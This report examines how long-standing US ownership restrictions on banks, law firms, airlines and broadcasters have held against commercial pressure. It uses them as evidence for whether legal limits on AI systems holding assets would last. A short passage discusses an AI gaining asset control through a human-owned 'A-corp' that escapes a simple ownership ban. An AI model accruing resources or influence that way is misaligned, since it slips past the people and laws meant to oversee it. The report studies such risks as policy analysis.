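# Legal ownership and control restrictions that held for decades against commercial pressure, and what they imply for limits on AI systems holding assets

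## What ownership restrictions are and how to tell whether one has held

An ownership restriction is a law or binding rule that limits who may own or control a kind of business or asset, regardless of what they do with it. American law contains several old ones. A retailer may not own an ordinary bank. In most states, only lawyers may own any part of a law firm. Foreign investors may hold only a limited share of an airline or, without special permission, of a broadcasting company. All four rules date from 1956 or earlier, although the one on banks applied only to owners of two or more banks until Congress extended it in 1970. They keep out buyers with money, some of whom have tried for decades to get in. Other restrictions have disappeared, or have remained law while businesses found ways around them.

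A newer, related question is whether the law could keep AI systems from owning or controlling assets, and how long such a limit would last once firms could profit from its removal. The older restrictions offer some evidence, but using it requires defining what it means for a restriction to hold.

### Who may own, and what owners may do

An ownership restriction limits who may own something, while a conduct rule limits what the owner may do. A ban on retailers owning banks is an ownership restriction, and a ban on unfair lending by banks is a conduct rule. Both can aim at the same harm, since a retailer's bank might refuse credit to competing shops or charge them more for it. Enforcing the conduct rule requires an examiner to go through loan files, compare similar borrowers, and decide whether a refusal reflected the borrower's prospects or the retailer's interests. For the ownership restriction,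 the examiner mostly needs to know who holds the shares.

Congress had this difference in mind when it drafted the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which separates banking from commerce. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, recounts that lawmakers did not expect every bank with commercial interests to abuse its position, but they worried about "subtle bias" in lending and thought it unrealistic to expect regulators to detect it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, reasoned similarly when it separated telephone carriers from data processing in the early 1970s. It was concerned that even the injured party might not know of the favouritism.

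Such a ban is convenient but crude. It excludes a retailer that would have run a bank scrupulously, and it doesn't stop a bank from lending unfairly for reasons unrelated to who owns it. Critics of the ban on non-lawyer owners make this objection. In a report urging reform, the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers (APRL, 2024) argues that a separate rule already requires every lawyer to exercise independent judgment, and that lawyers manage to do so while taking money from insurers, lenders and corporate employers. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how reliably anyone can tell when a lawyer's judgment has been compromised. Congress was pessimistic about detecting the equivalent problem in bank lending.

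In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. The 1956 Act, as amended in 1970, makes any company that controls even one bank a "bank holding company" and restricts its other businesses. The Act does not strictly forbid a retailer to buy a bank, but the retailer would have to give up retailing. The effect is an ownership restriction, and it seems sensible to classify such rules by their effect.

### Profits, votes and control

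Ownership of a company consists of several rights, which different people can hold. An ordinary share carries a claim on the profits and a vote, but companies can also issue shares without votes. An investor's voting interest, meaning its share of the votes, can therefore differ from its share of the profits. Actual control is the power to direct a company's decisions in practice, whatever the shareholding.

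Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with equal claims on its profits, but only 680 of them carry votes. An investor buys 170 of the voting shares and all 320 non-voting shares, which gives it 49% of the profits and 25% of the votes. The deal also gives it a contractual veto over the annual budget. Would the law allow this investment?

If the company is an airline and the investor is foreign, the investor's votes are within the legal limit, since the U.S. Code (2010) requires US citizens to hold at least 75% of the voting interest. The statute doesn't cap non-voting shares, but Department of Transportation guidance allows total foreign equity of up to 49%, generally where the investor's country has a liberal "open skies" aviation agreement with the United States or the stake is clearly passive, according to *U.S. Airlines* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The investor's veto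 is the main problem, because US citizens must also have actual control of the airline. Department officials judge control case by case, looking at debt, business relationships and influence over decisions. They told GAO that a foreign investor with less than 25% of the votes could still have actual control, while one with nearly half of the total equity might have little influence.

If the company is a bank and the investor a retailer, holding 25% of any class of voting shares counts as control, whatever the other facts. Selling a few shares to get below 25% would not help. Under its *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the Federal Reserve also presumes control when an investor combines as little as 5% of a class of voting shares with a contractual right that significantly restricts the company's major decisions. Its examples of such rights include restrictions on significant investments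 or expenditures, so a budget veto would normally qualify. With the veto, the investor is presumed to have control at 34 voting shares, well below the 25% threshold of 170.

In broadcasting, restrictions cover both the stock that foreigners own and the stock that they vote. The FCC's *Commission Policies and Procedures Under Section 310(b)(4) of the Communications Act* (2013) sets out a 25% benchmark for foreign stakes in a broadcaster's American parent. The investor's 49% stake exceeds the benchmark even though its votes do not, so it needs the FCC's approval. The U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions* sets a lower limit of 20% for foreign stakes in the company that holds the licence. For law firms, Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* forbids lawyers to practise for profit in a limited liability firm if a non-lawyer owns any interest in it, except that a dead lawyer's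 executor may hold the lawyer's stake for a reasonable time.

| Restriction | Year of origin | Party excluded | Numerical limit | Source and date of the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank ownership | 1956, extended to owners of a single bank in 1970 | Companies with commercial businesses | Control begins at 25% of any class of voting shares, or lower where there is a controlling influence | Federal Reserve, 2020 |
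| Law-firm ownership | 1928 | Anyone who is not a lawyer | Zero in most states | APRL, 2024 |
| Airline ownership | 1926 and 1938 | Foreign investors | 25% of votes; one-third of directors | GAO, 2019 |
| Broadcaster ownership | 1934, with earlier wording from 1912 | Foreign investors and governments | 20% of a licence holder; 25% of its US parent, unless the FCC approves more | FCC, 2013 |

Tests of control exist because investors can keep their stakes just below a numerical limit. Congress added "controlling influence" to banking law in 1970 for this reason. The Department of Transportation's *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006) traces the control requirement in aviation to decisions of an earlier agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress didn't write it into the statute until 2003. A test of control is harder to evade than a percentage, but the agency that interprets it can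 also relax it. In 2005 the Department of Transportation proposed letting some foreign investors manage much of an airline's commercial business while leaving the 25% limit unchanged. It later withdrew the plan.

### Workarounds and waivers

A workaround is a lawful arrangement that gives an excluded party much of what the restriction denies it. For example, a bank cannot buy shares in most American law firms, but it can lend to them. APRL points out that after even a technical default, the loan terms often give the lender far more power over the practice than a shareholder would have.

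A waiver procedure is a formal way for an authority to permit exceptions case by case, such as the FCC's power to approve foreign stakes above 25%. Waivers are easier to count than workarounds, because each waiver leaves an application and a decision, whereas a workaround may leave only private contracts. But the existence of a procedure is little guide to how often the authority grants exceptions. According to the broadcasters' trade association, the FCC had by 2013 issued about 150 rulings that let foreign investors exceed the 25% benchmark in telecommunications carriers. Broadcasters come under the same subsection of the statute, but a coalition of them complained that in over 80 years the FCC had failed to use its discretion in their favour. The FCC replied that it would consider their applications case by case.

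### How to observe commercial pressure

A restriction that nobody wants to break will last indefinitely, so its survival doesn't show that it can withstand commercial pressure. Commercial pressure here means efforts by firms and investors to remove, loosen or get around a restriction because they would profit from doing so. These efforts leave records, which makes them easier to observe than motives.

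Applications are the plainest evidence of commercial pressure. In 2006 the Department of Transportation reviewed Virgin America's application to fly as a US airline and found that Britain's Virgin Group controlled the company. Virgin America rearranged its ownership and management, and received its certificate in 2007. Agency dockets record lobbying, such as the broadcasters' petition of 2012. Failed bills and proposals are also on public record. GAO lists attempts in 1991, 2003 and 2018 to raise the airline voting limit to 49%, none of which passed Congress. Lawsuits are evidence that someone thought the outcome was worth paying legal fees for. Interamericas Investments, an investment company, challenged the Federal Reserve in a federal appeals court, which held in 1997 that control of a bank requires only "the mere potential for manipulation".

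Another kind of evidence is the money firms spend on workarounds, including those that fail. Avvo, a lawyer-rating website, built a service for hiring lawyers at affordable rates and kept part of each fee. Bar ethics committees in several states condemned lawyers' participation, and Avvo abandoned the service.

Commercial pressure on a restriction also changes over time. In the 2006 airline proceeding, United argued that American carriers struggled to raise long-term capital and needed foreign investors. By 2019, investment-bank analysts were telling GAO that the major airlines had no interest in new capital and were buying back their own shares, and only one US airline had foreign investment near the 25% limit. The airline rule's survival in 2006 is therefore better evidence of its strength than its survival in 2019.

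Companies also disagree about these restrictions. The Department of Transportation recorded that Delta, United and FedEx supported the 2006 proposal, while Continental, US Airways and the main unions opposed it. A restriction that has lasted despite opposition may have done so partly because wealthy interests supported it.

### Held, bypassed or repealed

An ownership restriction can hold, be bypassed, or be repealed. It has held if it is still law and still governs most of the activity it was meant to cover. It has been bypassed if it is still law but much of that activity has moved to forms it does not cover. It has been repealed if lawmakers have removed it, or rewritten it so that the excluded party may own and control the business. Raising an ownership limit does not necessarily repeal the restriction. Canada raised its foreign-ownership limit for airlines from 25% to 49% of votes in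 2018, but it capped any single foreign investor at 25% and still required Canadians to control the airline.

These labels rest on three measures: the text of the rule, the number and size of its exceptions, and the share of the activity now outside it. The three can diverge, as they do for law firms. The text has changed little. APRL finds the core prohibitions of 1928 still present in the American Bar Association's model rule, which most states follow and which the American Bar Association reaffirmed in 2022. But exceptions have accumulated. The model rule contains four, including profit-sharing with employees and fee-sharing with non-profit organisations, and APRL lists several more that have developed around it, though APRL wants the rule changed and so has a reason to make the list look long. Some firms now operate outside the rule. Arizona abolished its version in 2021 and had licensed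 over 100 firms open to non-lawyer owners by October 2024, and Utah had authorised 51 entities under a pilot programme as of January 2024. These figures count firms, which might do very little of the country's legal work. Whether the restriction has held also depends on the state, since Arizona has repealed a restriction that Massachusetts keeps.

The third measure also requires deciding what the activity is. The broadcasting limit covers its whole field if the activity is holding broadcast licences, but if it is foreign influence over what Americans watch and hear, a good deal now falls outside the limit. One radio and television company complained to the FCC in 2013 that it had to compete with Netflix, Apple and Google, none of them subject to the same limit. The original lawmakers' purpose is the best guide to what the activity is, but purposes can be vague, and "most" and "much" are also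 inexact. For a borderline restriction, the results on each measure are therefore more useful than a verdict on whether it held.

### Why survivors alone mislead

The four restrictions in the table were chosen because they lasted, so they are a poor sample for finding out why restrictions last. Suppose thirty-two out of forty restrictions rest on a national-security argument, but the argument makes no difference, and a quarter of the restrictions survive both with it and without it. Eight of the ten survivors will then have a national-security argument behind them, and anyone who studied only those ten would probably conclude that the argument had saved them. Avoiding this mistake requires looking at the failures too, and asking which features the survivors have that the failures lack.

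Many ownership restrictions have failed. Khan describes how American lawmakers and regulators once routinely kept dominant firms in network industries out of neighbouring lines of business, then largely abandoned the practice. A restriction that lasts seventy years therefore looks like an exception. Four surviving restrictions from a single country cannot show how often restrictions last. At most, they can suggest mechanisms that help restrictions last, which can then be tested against the failures.

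The same caution applies to AI asset authority, meaning the power of an AI system to own, hold, spend or direct assets, in law or in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, lists limits on AI ownership of assets as a possible safeguard against excessive AI influence, but predicts that such safeguards will mostly be stopgaps. One reason it gives is commercial pressure between countries, since those that give up the economic benefits of AI may end up weaker than those that do not. The older cases can help test this prediction about whether restrictions would hold.

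The distinction between ownership and control also applies to AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity with a human owner that holds assets for an AI system to use. It suggests that the owner might sometimes find it worthwhile to pay the AI a "salary" by letting it spend some of those assets on its own goals. The AI system would legally own nothing, so a statute that only barred AI systems from owning property might well not cover the arrangement. To find out who controlled the A-corp, an official would have to ask the sort of questions that the Department of Transportation asks about an airline.

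## Keeping commercial companies from owning banks

American banks need a charter from a state or the federal government. A chartered bank can take deposits insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency that repays depositors up to a legal limit when a bank fails. Insured savers have little reason to worry about the bank's finances, so they accept modest interest and seldom rush to withdraw. A charter also gives the bank direct access to the payment system, where banks settle cheques, card payments and transfers. Zywicki (2026), in *Tear Down This Wall*, attributes the demand for charters to these two privileges, which other firms generally cannot reproduce.

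Retailers and carmakers have wanted to own banks for different reasons. When Wal-Mart planned a bank in 2005, it mainly wanted to process customers' payments in its own stores. It could then have stopped paying other banks to do so (Wilmarth 2007, *Wal-Mart and the Separation of Banking and Commerce*). Carmakers are more interested in deposits. Ford Credit, Ford's finance company, lends to people buying Fords and borrows the money in the capital markets. An insured bank could fund the same loans more cheaply from savings accounts. Wilmarth (2025), writing to the FDIC with two consumer groups, objected that Ford would escape the discipline of the markets and that taxpayers would ultimately stand behind the deposits.

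This public backing is a large part of the case for keeping commercial companies out of banking. A carmaker sells more cars if its bank lends on easy terms, and the insurance fund bears some of the loss if the bank fails because borrowers don't repay. The carmaker also gets cheap funding that its competitors may lack. Both arguments add to the older worry about biased lending.

### Gaps opened and closed, 1956 to 1999

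Before 1956 the law limited what banks could do but put few limits on the companies that owned them. Ford and Sears both operated banks, according to *A bank by any other name* (Johnson and Kaufman, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2007). Congress worried most about Transamerica, which controlled Bank of America and dozens of other banks, along with a film studio, an airline and a car-rental business. Congressional investigators found little evidence that Transamerica had abused its position, as Zywicki points out, so lawmakers were acting mostly on what they feared might happen.

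The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred any company that owned two or more banks from also owning commercial businesses. A company with only one bank could still own any other business, and the number of companies that did so rose sharply.

Meanwhile, Congress was narrowing the definition of a bank. The 1956 Act had counted savings banks and trust companies as banks. In 1966 Congress limited the term to institutions that accepted demand deposits, which customers have a legal right to withdraw at any time, as from a current account. The Senate committee explained that the Act's purpose was to restrain control over commercial credit, and that covering savings banks did not serve it. The committee also wanted to leave out the owners of industrial banks, which were then small consumer lenders.

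In 1970 Congress extended the Act to owners of a single bank. In the same amendments it again narrowed the definition of a bank, this time to institutions that both accepted demand deposits and made commercial loans. A company could therefore buy a bank, end either activity, and keep the bank without becoming a bank holding company. Sears did this in 1985, when it acquired Greenwood Trust to support its new Discover credit card and removed the bank's authority to make commercial loans.

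These institutions became known as "nonbank banks", and most of the new ones belonged to groups that also owned non-financial firms. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate that the nonbank bank had become "a device for tearing down the separation of commerce and banking".

Congress closed this gap with the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, which extended the legal definition of a bank to any bank with FDIC insurance, whatever business it did. Companies could keep the nonbank banks they already owned, subject to limits on growth. The new definition also covered institutions that Congress did not want to include, so Congress added exemptions for several types, including savings and loan associations, credit card banks and most industrial loan companies (ILCs). Senators Jake Garn of Utah and Alan Cranston of California, whose states had the most ILCs, added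 the ILC exemption during the final drafting. According to Johnson and Kaufman, the largest ILC at that time had about $400 million in assets, which is small for a bank.

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, specialise in mortgages. Until 1999, a commercial company could own one thrift without facing the usual restrictions, but the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act closed this route to new buyers. Congress was still keeping commerce out of banking, even though the same law removed most of the separation between commercial and investment banking.

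Wilmarth counts four times since 1956 that Congress passed laws of this kind after realising that commercial firms were widely buying banks or other insured institutions. Congress was sometimes slow to act. The 1956 law did not cover owners of a single bank for its first fourteen years, and the ILC exemption was still open in 2026, after 39 years.

### The industrial loan company exemption

Industrial loan companies (ILCs) began in the early 1900s as lenders to working people whom larger institutions served badly. The law firm Goodwin's guide, *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026), explains when a company can own an ILC without becoming a bank holding company. The ILC must be chartered in a state that, on 5 March 1987, required ILCs to have FDIC insurance or was considering a law to require it. It must also either hold no more than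 $100 million in assets or not accept demand deposits.

An ILC that refuses demand deposits can still offer negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts, on which customers write cheques much as they would on a current account. According to Wilmarth, an ILC can provide cheque-writing accounts to everyone except for-profit businesses. A Utah ILC may also call itself a bank, and in 2007 it could open new branches in 34 other states.

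With these powers, the sector grew quickly. Johnson and Kaufman put total ILC assets at under $5 billion in 1987 and over $150 billion at the end of 2006. In a letter to the FDIC (Senate Banking Committee 2025), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim gave the 2006 total as more than $200 billion. The senators' figure is probably better for the end of that year, because the fifteen largest ILCs that Johnson and Kaufman list at that date add up to $200.4 billion. Johnson and Kaufman's lower total may come from earlier in 2006, like several other statistics in their article. They calculated that ILCs held less than 2% of the assets of all insured institutions, and the share would still be under 3% with the higher total.

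These growth figures exaggerate how far commercial companies had moved into banking, because most of this money was in ILCs owned by financial firms. Merrill Lynch had the largest, with $67 billion, followed by UBS, American Express and Morgan Stanley. Among the fifteen largest, only those listed under General Motors, BMW and General Electric had commercial parents, and these held about 12% of the group's assets. Wilmarth counted 58 ILCs in early 2007, fifteen of them owned by commercial firms. Financial firms had their own reason to use the exemption, since it spared the parent company from Federal Reserve supervision.

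The timing suggests that some buyers moved from one exemption to another. All but $15 billion of the growth came after 1998, around the time Congress closed the thrift exemption. But Utah had lifted a moratorium on new ILC charters in 1997, and its supportive regulators attracted much of the business, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

By 2025 there were 23 industrial banks with $247.4 billion in assets, according to FDIC figures that the two Senate Banking Committee members cited. Industrial bank assets had grown by less than a quarter since 2006, more slowly than consumer prices.

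### Wal-Mart's application, 2005 to 2007

In July 2005 Wal-Mart applied to Utah for an ILC charter and to the FDIC for the insurance that Utah required. The proposed bank would process card and cheque payments from Wal-Mart stores and sell certificates of deposit to charities and, through brokers, to individuals. It would have no branches and make no loans. Wal-Mart expected it to bring in only $10 million in its third year.

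Many opponents didn't believe that Wal-Mart would stop there, because it had already tried three times to put full-service bank branches in its stores. The 1999 Act ended its attempt to buy a thrift in Oklahoma. It then proposed a joint venture with a thrift owned by Toronto-Dominion Bank, but the federal thrift regulator rejected the plan after finding that Wal-Mart employees would be directly involved in running the branches. When it tried to buy an ILC in California, the state legislature passed a law in 2002 barring commercial firms from acquiring ILCs chartered there. Colorado passed a similar law the next year. Wilmarth shared the opponents' suspicion, partly because $10 million seemed a poor reward for such an expensive application. In November 2006, while the application was still pending, Wal-Mart's Mexican subsidiary won approval for a full-service bank.

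The opposition included community bankers, labour unions, grocery and convenience stores, community activists and Federal Reserve officials. Some had an obvious commercial interest in keeping Wal-Mart out. The opponents' arguments also went beyond the general case for separating banking from commerce. One witness estimated that the bank would process more than $170 billion of transactions a year, so a failure to settle them could spread losses to other banks. Another opponent saw a conflict of interest, because a bank that starts electronic debits for a merchant must monitor the merchant's creditworthiness, and here the merchant would own the bank.

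The FDIC held three days of hearings. By Wilmarth's count, 55 of the 67 witnesses opposed the application and nine supported it. The agency also received more than 13,800 written comments, most of them hostile, and 98 members of Congress asked it to suspend all such applications.

Some of this hostility was directed at Wal-Mart in particular. In 2004 Target, another large retailer, had applied for a Utah ILC under the same exemption as Wal-Mart. Johnson and Kaufman report that FDIC staff considered Target's application routine enough to approve without sending it to the agency's board, and the public barely objected.

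On 28 July 2006 the FDIC imposed a six-month moratorium on ILC applications. It invited comments on twelve policy questions and received more than 12,600 responses, of which over 80% opposed further purchases of ILCs by commercial firms. On 31 January 2007 the agency lifted the moratorium for financial companies and extended it by a year for commercial ones. It wanted to give Congress time to legislate, and it doubted that its own powers could control the risks from commercial parent companies.

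Wal-Mart withdrew its application on 16 March 2007. Wilmarth thought the company had concluded that the application was making a statutory ban more likely. The company remained interested, and its chief executive, Lee Scott, said soon afterwards that it was looking for "another bite of that apple". In May the House of Representatives passed a bill to bar most companies from owning an ILC if more than 15% of their revenue came from non-financial activities. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on an identical bill in October, but the bill never became law and the exemption survived. If Wilmarth was right about Wal-Mart's motive, the withdrawal achieved its purpose.

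For more than a decade afterwards, the exemption was of little use to new commercial buyers. Home Depot dropped its bid for an ILC in January 2008, and Congress brought back the moratorium in 2010. According to the two Senate Banking Committee members, the FDIC approved no commercially owned ILC between 2006 and 2019. For much of this period, the restriction was tighter in practice than in law, and it depended on the FDIC's willingness to delay.

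### New approvals in 2026

The FDIC approved ILCs for Square, a payments company, and Nelnet, a student-loan company, in 2020, and for Thrivent, a financial-services organisation, in 2024. Lawson and Mangulabnan (2026), reporting for S&P Global, count only three approvals between 2006 and 2025. The true number may be slightly higher, since Goodwin refers to approvals in 2008.

The FDIC's position changed under President Trump's second administration. By July 2025 it had withdrawn a proposal for tighter rules on ILC parents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and was asking for public comments on the whole subject. Warren and Kim responded by requesting a new moratorium. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, also wanted the FDIC to pause new applications, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Calls for Enhanced FDIC Regulation of Industrial Loan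 Companies*. The FDIC instead approved four ILCs in four months.

| Bank | Parent's business | First application | FDIC approval | Minimum capital as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Credit Bank | Cars | July 2022 | 22 January 2026 | 15% |
| GM Financial Bank | Cars | December 2020 | 22 January 2026 | 15% |
| Edward Jones Bank | Investment services | July 2020 | February 2026 | 9% |
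| Stellantis Bank USA | Cars | 2025 | May 2026 | 15% |

The capital requirement is the main safeguard. Under a 15% ratio, at least $15 of every $100 in assets must be the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, told reporters that such ratios were much higher than for typical insured institutions and had helped persuade the agency to allow the applications. The FDIC (2026) applied the 15% minimum to Stellantis and the two American carmakers. The FDIC (2026) set a 9% minimum for Edward Jones, whose business is already financial.

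Ford must start its bank with $1.5 billion in capital and GM with $667 million. At a 15% ratio of capital to assets, these sums would support assets of up to $10 billion and about $4.4 billion, together roughly 6% of industrial banks' total assets in 2025. Both companies could add capital later and grow their banks beyond this.

The FDIC's *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance* order for Ford also includes conditions meant to separate the bank from its parent. Most of the bank's directors must be independent of Ford, and the bank must set its own operating policies. It needs FDIC approval for new contracts to receive important services from Ford, and for any dividends in its first three years. Ford must agree to support the bank's capital and to let the FDIC examine the parent companies. In effect, the agency has replaced an ownership restriction with conduct rules, which will work only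 if its examiners can tell when Ford is influencing the bank's decisions. Goodwin notes that similar conditions in 2008 limited the parent's other activities, but the 2026 conditions do not.

Community bankers objected again, and their trade association said it had serious concerns about the Ford and GM approvals (ICBA, 2026). But the approvals had precedent, since BMW and Toyota already owned ILCs. An application from a retailer or a large technology company would be a harder test. PayPal had also applied, and Affirm, which lends to shoppers, announced an application in January 2026. Affirm's chief executive warned investors that the process could take years and might end in refusal.

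Nissan withdrew its application, citing a review of the project's "scope, timing and requirements" and a difficult financial year (reported on 24 August in Sanneh, 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*). Successful applicants lose their approval if they do not establish the bank within twelve months, unless the FDIC grants an extension.

Two further changes made entry easier. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*, described a new procedure that gives qualified applicants for new banks a provisional answer within 120 days, whereas Ford had waited 1,280 days. In September the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, conditionally approved a credit card bank for the card issuer Mission Lane. It was the first in two decades to use the separate exemption for credit card banks that Congress created in 1987, according to Lucy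 (2026) in *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years*. Mission Lane is a financial company, so its charter does not itself mix banking with commerce, but regulators revived another little-used exemption by approving it.

### Extending the rule to stablecoins

While the FDIC was reconsidering ILCs, Congress applied the separation of banking and commerce to payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer will redeem at a fixed price, such as one dollar. The issuer takes in customers' money and owes it back, much as a bank does with deposits, but without federal insurance. A large retailer with its own stablecoin could gain some of the advantages of a bank without a bank charter.

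The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, restricts which non-bank companies can issue stablecoins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), non-bank issuers must generally be either financial firms or non-financial firms that are not public companies. A public non-financial company can issue stablecoins only if the Treasury Secretary and the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC unanimously find that it poses no risk to the banking or financial system and will comply with certain requirements.

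This waiver procedure has three vetoes, so on paper it is stricter than the ILC exemption, under which the FDIC alone can approve federal insurance. But the clause also leaves a gap, because a privately held retailer does not need the unanimous finding.

The restriction on bank ownership could also weaken if companies had less need for a bank charter. In May 2026 President Trump ordered the Federal Reserve to consider giving non-banks more access to its payment systems. With that access, a company in Wal-Mart's position in 2005 might get much of what it wanted without owning a bank.

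### The arguments for abolition and retention

Zywicki would replace the separation with conduct rules. His paper comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies with interests on both sides. He accepts that the separation made some sense when many towns had only one or two banks, because a bank that favoured its own businesses could ruin a local competitor. Borrowers can now turn to national banks, online lenders and the capital markets, and supervisors have tools that earlier ones lacked, including stress tests and limits on dealings between a bank and its affiliates. He would have supervisors use these tools against specific abuses. As a smaller step, he suggests letting banking groups do a limited amount of commercial business.

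Zywicki also argues that the ban no longer stops what it was meant to stop. Sears became the country's largest credit-card issuer while remaining a retailer. After failing to get a charter, Wal-Mart opened Money Centers that offered cheque cashing, money orders and transfers, often at much lower prices than existing providers charged. Financial technology firms now design and market accounts that a partner bank legally holds. He thinks these partnerships recreate the risks of common ownership through contracts, which are harder for outsiders to see.

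Wilmarth wants stricter supervision of the same partnerships. He and his co-signatories cite Evolve Bank & Trust, which they say completely failed to monitor the account-keeping of Synapse, a technology company it worked with. This example shows that contracts between banks and other firms can go wrong, but not whether common ownership would have been safer.

The two sides disagree most directly about the safety record of ILCs. Zywicki writes that no commercially owned ILC has ever failed at a cost to the insurance fund. Wilmarth's main counterexample is GMAC, General Motors' financing affiliate, whose group included a Utah ILC with $33 billion in assets. GMAC faced insolvency in 2008, got emergency permission to become a bank holding company, and then received over $40 billion in federal assistance. The two Senate Banking Committee members put the bailout at $17 billion, apparently because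 they left out debt guarantees and emergency lending.

Both claims can be true, because a bank does not count as a loss to the insurance fund if the government rescues its parent. Zywicki's record is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Commercial companies also owned only fifteen banks in 2007, and a group that small could easily include no examples of a rare but expensive kind of failure.

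GMAC is imperfect evidence for Wilmarth's argument, too. General Motors had given up full ownership by then, and many of the losses came from subprime mortgages, a financial business. Wilmarth also lists six other groups whose crises required some form of federal intervention, but five were finance or securities firms, and only GE Capital had an industrial parent. These cases support his claim that a parent's troubles spread to its bank, but they are much weaker evidence that commercial parents are worse than financial ones, which is what would justify excluding commercial parents.

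Wilmarth's stronger argument is that if a carmaker owns a bank, somebody has to supervise the carmaker too, because its decisions can sink the bank. In 2007 the FDIC had no authority to supervise a commercial group as a whole, and Wilmarth opposed giving it any. He thought the FDIC lacked the expertise, investors would come to expect bailouts for companies under its supervision, and powerful owners would lobby for lenient treatment. Keeping commercial companies out of banking avoids the need to supervise them. Zywicki's answer depends on supervisors being able to isolate a bank from its owner. The 2026 approvals will test this, though probably not until there is a bad downturn in the car industry.

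### Has the restriction held?

Congress has mostly made the text of the restriction stricter, extending it in 1970, 1987 and 1999 and applying the principle beyond banks in the GENIUS Act. The exceptions are harder to assess, because the ILC exemption is broad as written but commercial companies have made limited use of it. Even at the end of 2006, after years of rapid growth, the large ILCs with commercial parents held well under 1% of the assets of insured institutions.

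How much banking commercial companies do outside the restriction depends on what counts as banking. If it means lending to consumers and handling their payments, they have done a great deal of it for decades. Starbucks alone held about $1.8 billion in prepaid balances on gift cards and its app in 2025, according to Zywicki. But the Senate committee of 1966 described the Act's purpose as preventing concentrated control of commercial bank credit and its abuse for the benefit of affiliated businesses. Starbucks's prepaid balances have little to do with that. Sears had to give up commercial lending at Greenwood Trust to keep its bank, so even this well-known workaround did not allow it to make commercial loans, the activity that most concerned Congress.

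On this reading, the restriction had held as of September 2026, although consumer finance and payments partly bypassed it. It is less secure than it was in 2019 because the FDIC can admit more commercial owners without a vote in Congress. Three more carmakers owning banks would not change this conclusion, but approval for a retailer or technology company as large as Wal-Mart or Amazon might, especially if its bank began lending to other businesses.

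## Keeping non-lawyers from owning law firms

Lawyers and judges wrote the restriction on law firm ownership, whereas Congress wrote the one on bank ownership. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, publishes model rules of professional conduct. Under its Model Rule 5.4, a lawyer may not share legal fees with a non-lawyer, or form a partnership with one if any of the partnership's work is the practice of law. Kansas courts' *Rule 5.4*, which follows the model, forbids a lawyer to practise in a for-profit company if a non-lawyer is an owner, director or officer, or has the right to direct the lawyer's professional judgment. According to the official comment, the limits on fee sharing protect the lawyer's independence.

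The rule covers fees as well as shares, so it prohibits more than a restriction on ownership alone would. A lawyer who pays a marketing company a tenth of every fee breaks the rule, even if the company owns no part of the firm and takes no interest in how the lawyer handles the cases.

Each state's supreme court regulates the lawyers there, and ABA resolutions can persuade those courts but not bind them, according to Legal Futures' *US lawyers uphold opposition to non-lawyer ownership of firms*. The *Pennsylvania Rules of Professional Conduct* (2024), for example, took effect in April 1988 under an order the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania made in October 1987.

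States have traditionally enforced the rule by disciplining lawyers, as the law firm Clark Hill notes. The most serious penalty is disbarment, which takes away a lawyer's licence to practise. Investors have no licence to lose, so this system can't punish them directly. But an investor who wants part of a law firm needs lawyers to agree to the deal, and those lawyers would be risking their careers.

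### Failed attempts to relax the rule

At the start of the twentieth century, some large corporations employed salaried lawyers, sold their services to the public, and kept the fees. Courts and legislatures stopped this. New York's highest court declared in 1910 that legal practice was "not a business open to all, but a personal right". Saavedra Teuton's *One Small Step and a Giant Leap* traces the ABA's ban on fee sharing to 1928, when the association wanted to keep large banks from taking over legal work and probably also to stop "ambulance chasers", who solicit accident victims as clients.

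The first serious attempt to relax the ban came from an ABA commission, led by Robert Kutak, that was drafting new model rules. It proposed letting lawyers work in firms that non-lawyers partly owned or managed, provided the firm preserved the lawyers' independent judgment and followed the existing rules on confidentiality, advertising and fees. In effect, the proposal would have replaced an ownership restriction with conduct rules. The commission warned that people could see the ban as economic protectionism that did little for ethics.

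The ABA's delegates rejected the proposal and kept the traditional ban in the Model Rules of 1983. Some doubted that non-lawyer managers would understand a lawyer's duties to clients. Others worried that large corporations would dominate the market, which became known as the "fear of Sears". The worry had some basis, since Sears bought a bank two years later.

In the late 1990s the likely buyers were accounting firms, which wanted to offer legal advice alongside their other services. Another ABA commission recommended allowing these "multidisciplinary practices", but in July 2000 the delegates voted it down by about three to one. The count was 314 to 106 according to Telberg (2000), *Bar Association Spurns Multi-Disciplinary Practices*, and 316 to 105 according to a letter in the Journal of Accountancy's *News or Views?* (2000). The resolution called fee sharing and non-lawyer ownership "inconsistent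 with the core values of the legal profession".

Paton (2010) accepts in *Multidisciplinary Practice Redux* that the delegates had legitimate concerns about conflicts of interest, independence and the confidentiality of legal advice, but argues that talk of core values also served to protect lawyers from competition. Telberg reported at the time that most long-standing observers thought the vote could not keep accountants and lawyers from working together because market forces were too strong. They underestimated the rule, at least for a while. None of the four largest accounting firms won permission to own an American law firm until 2025, when one did so in a state that had abolished the ban.

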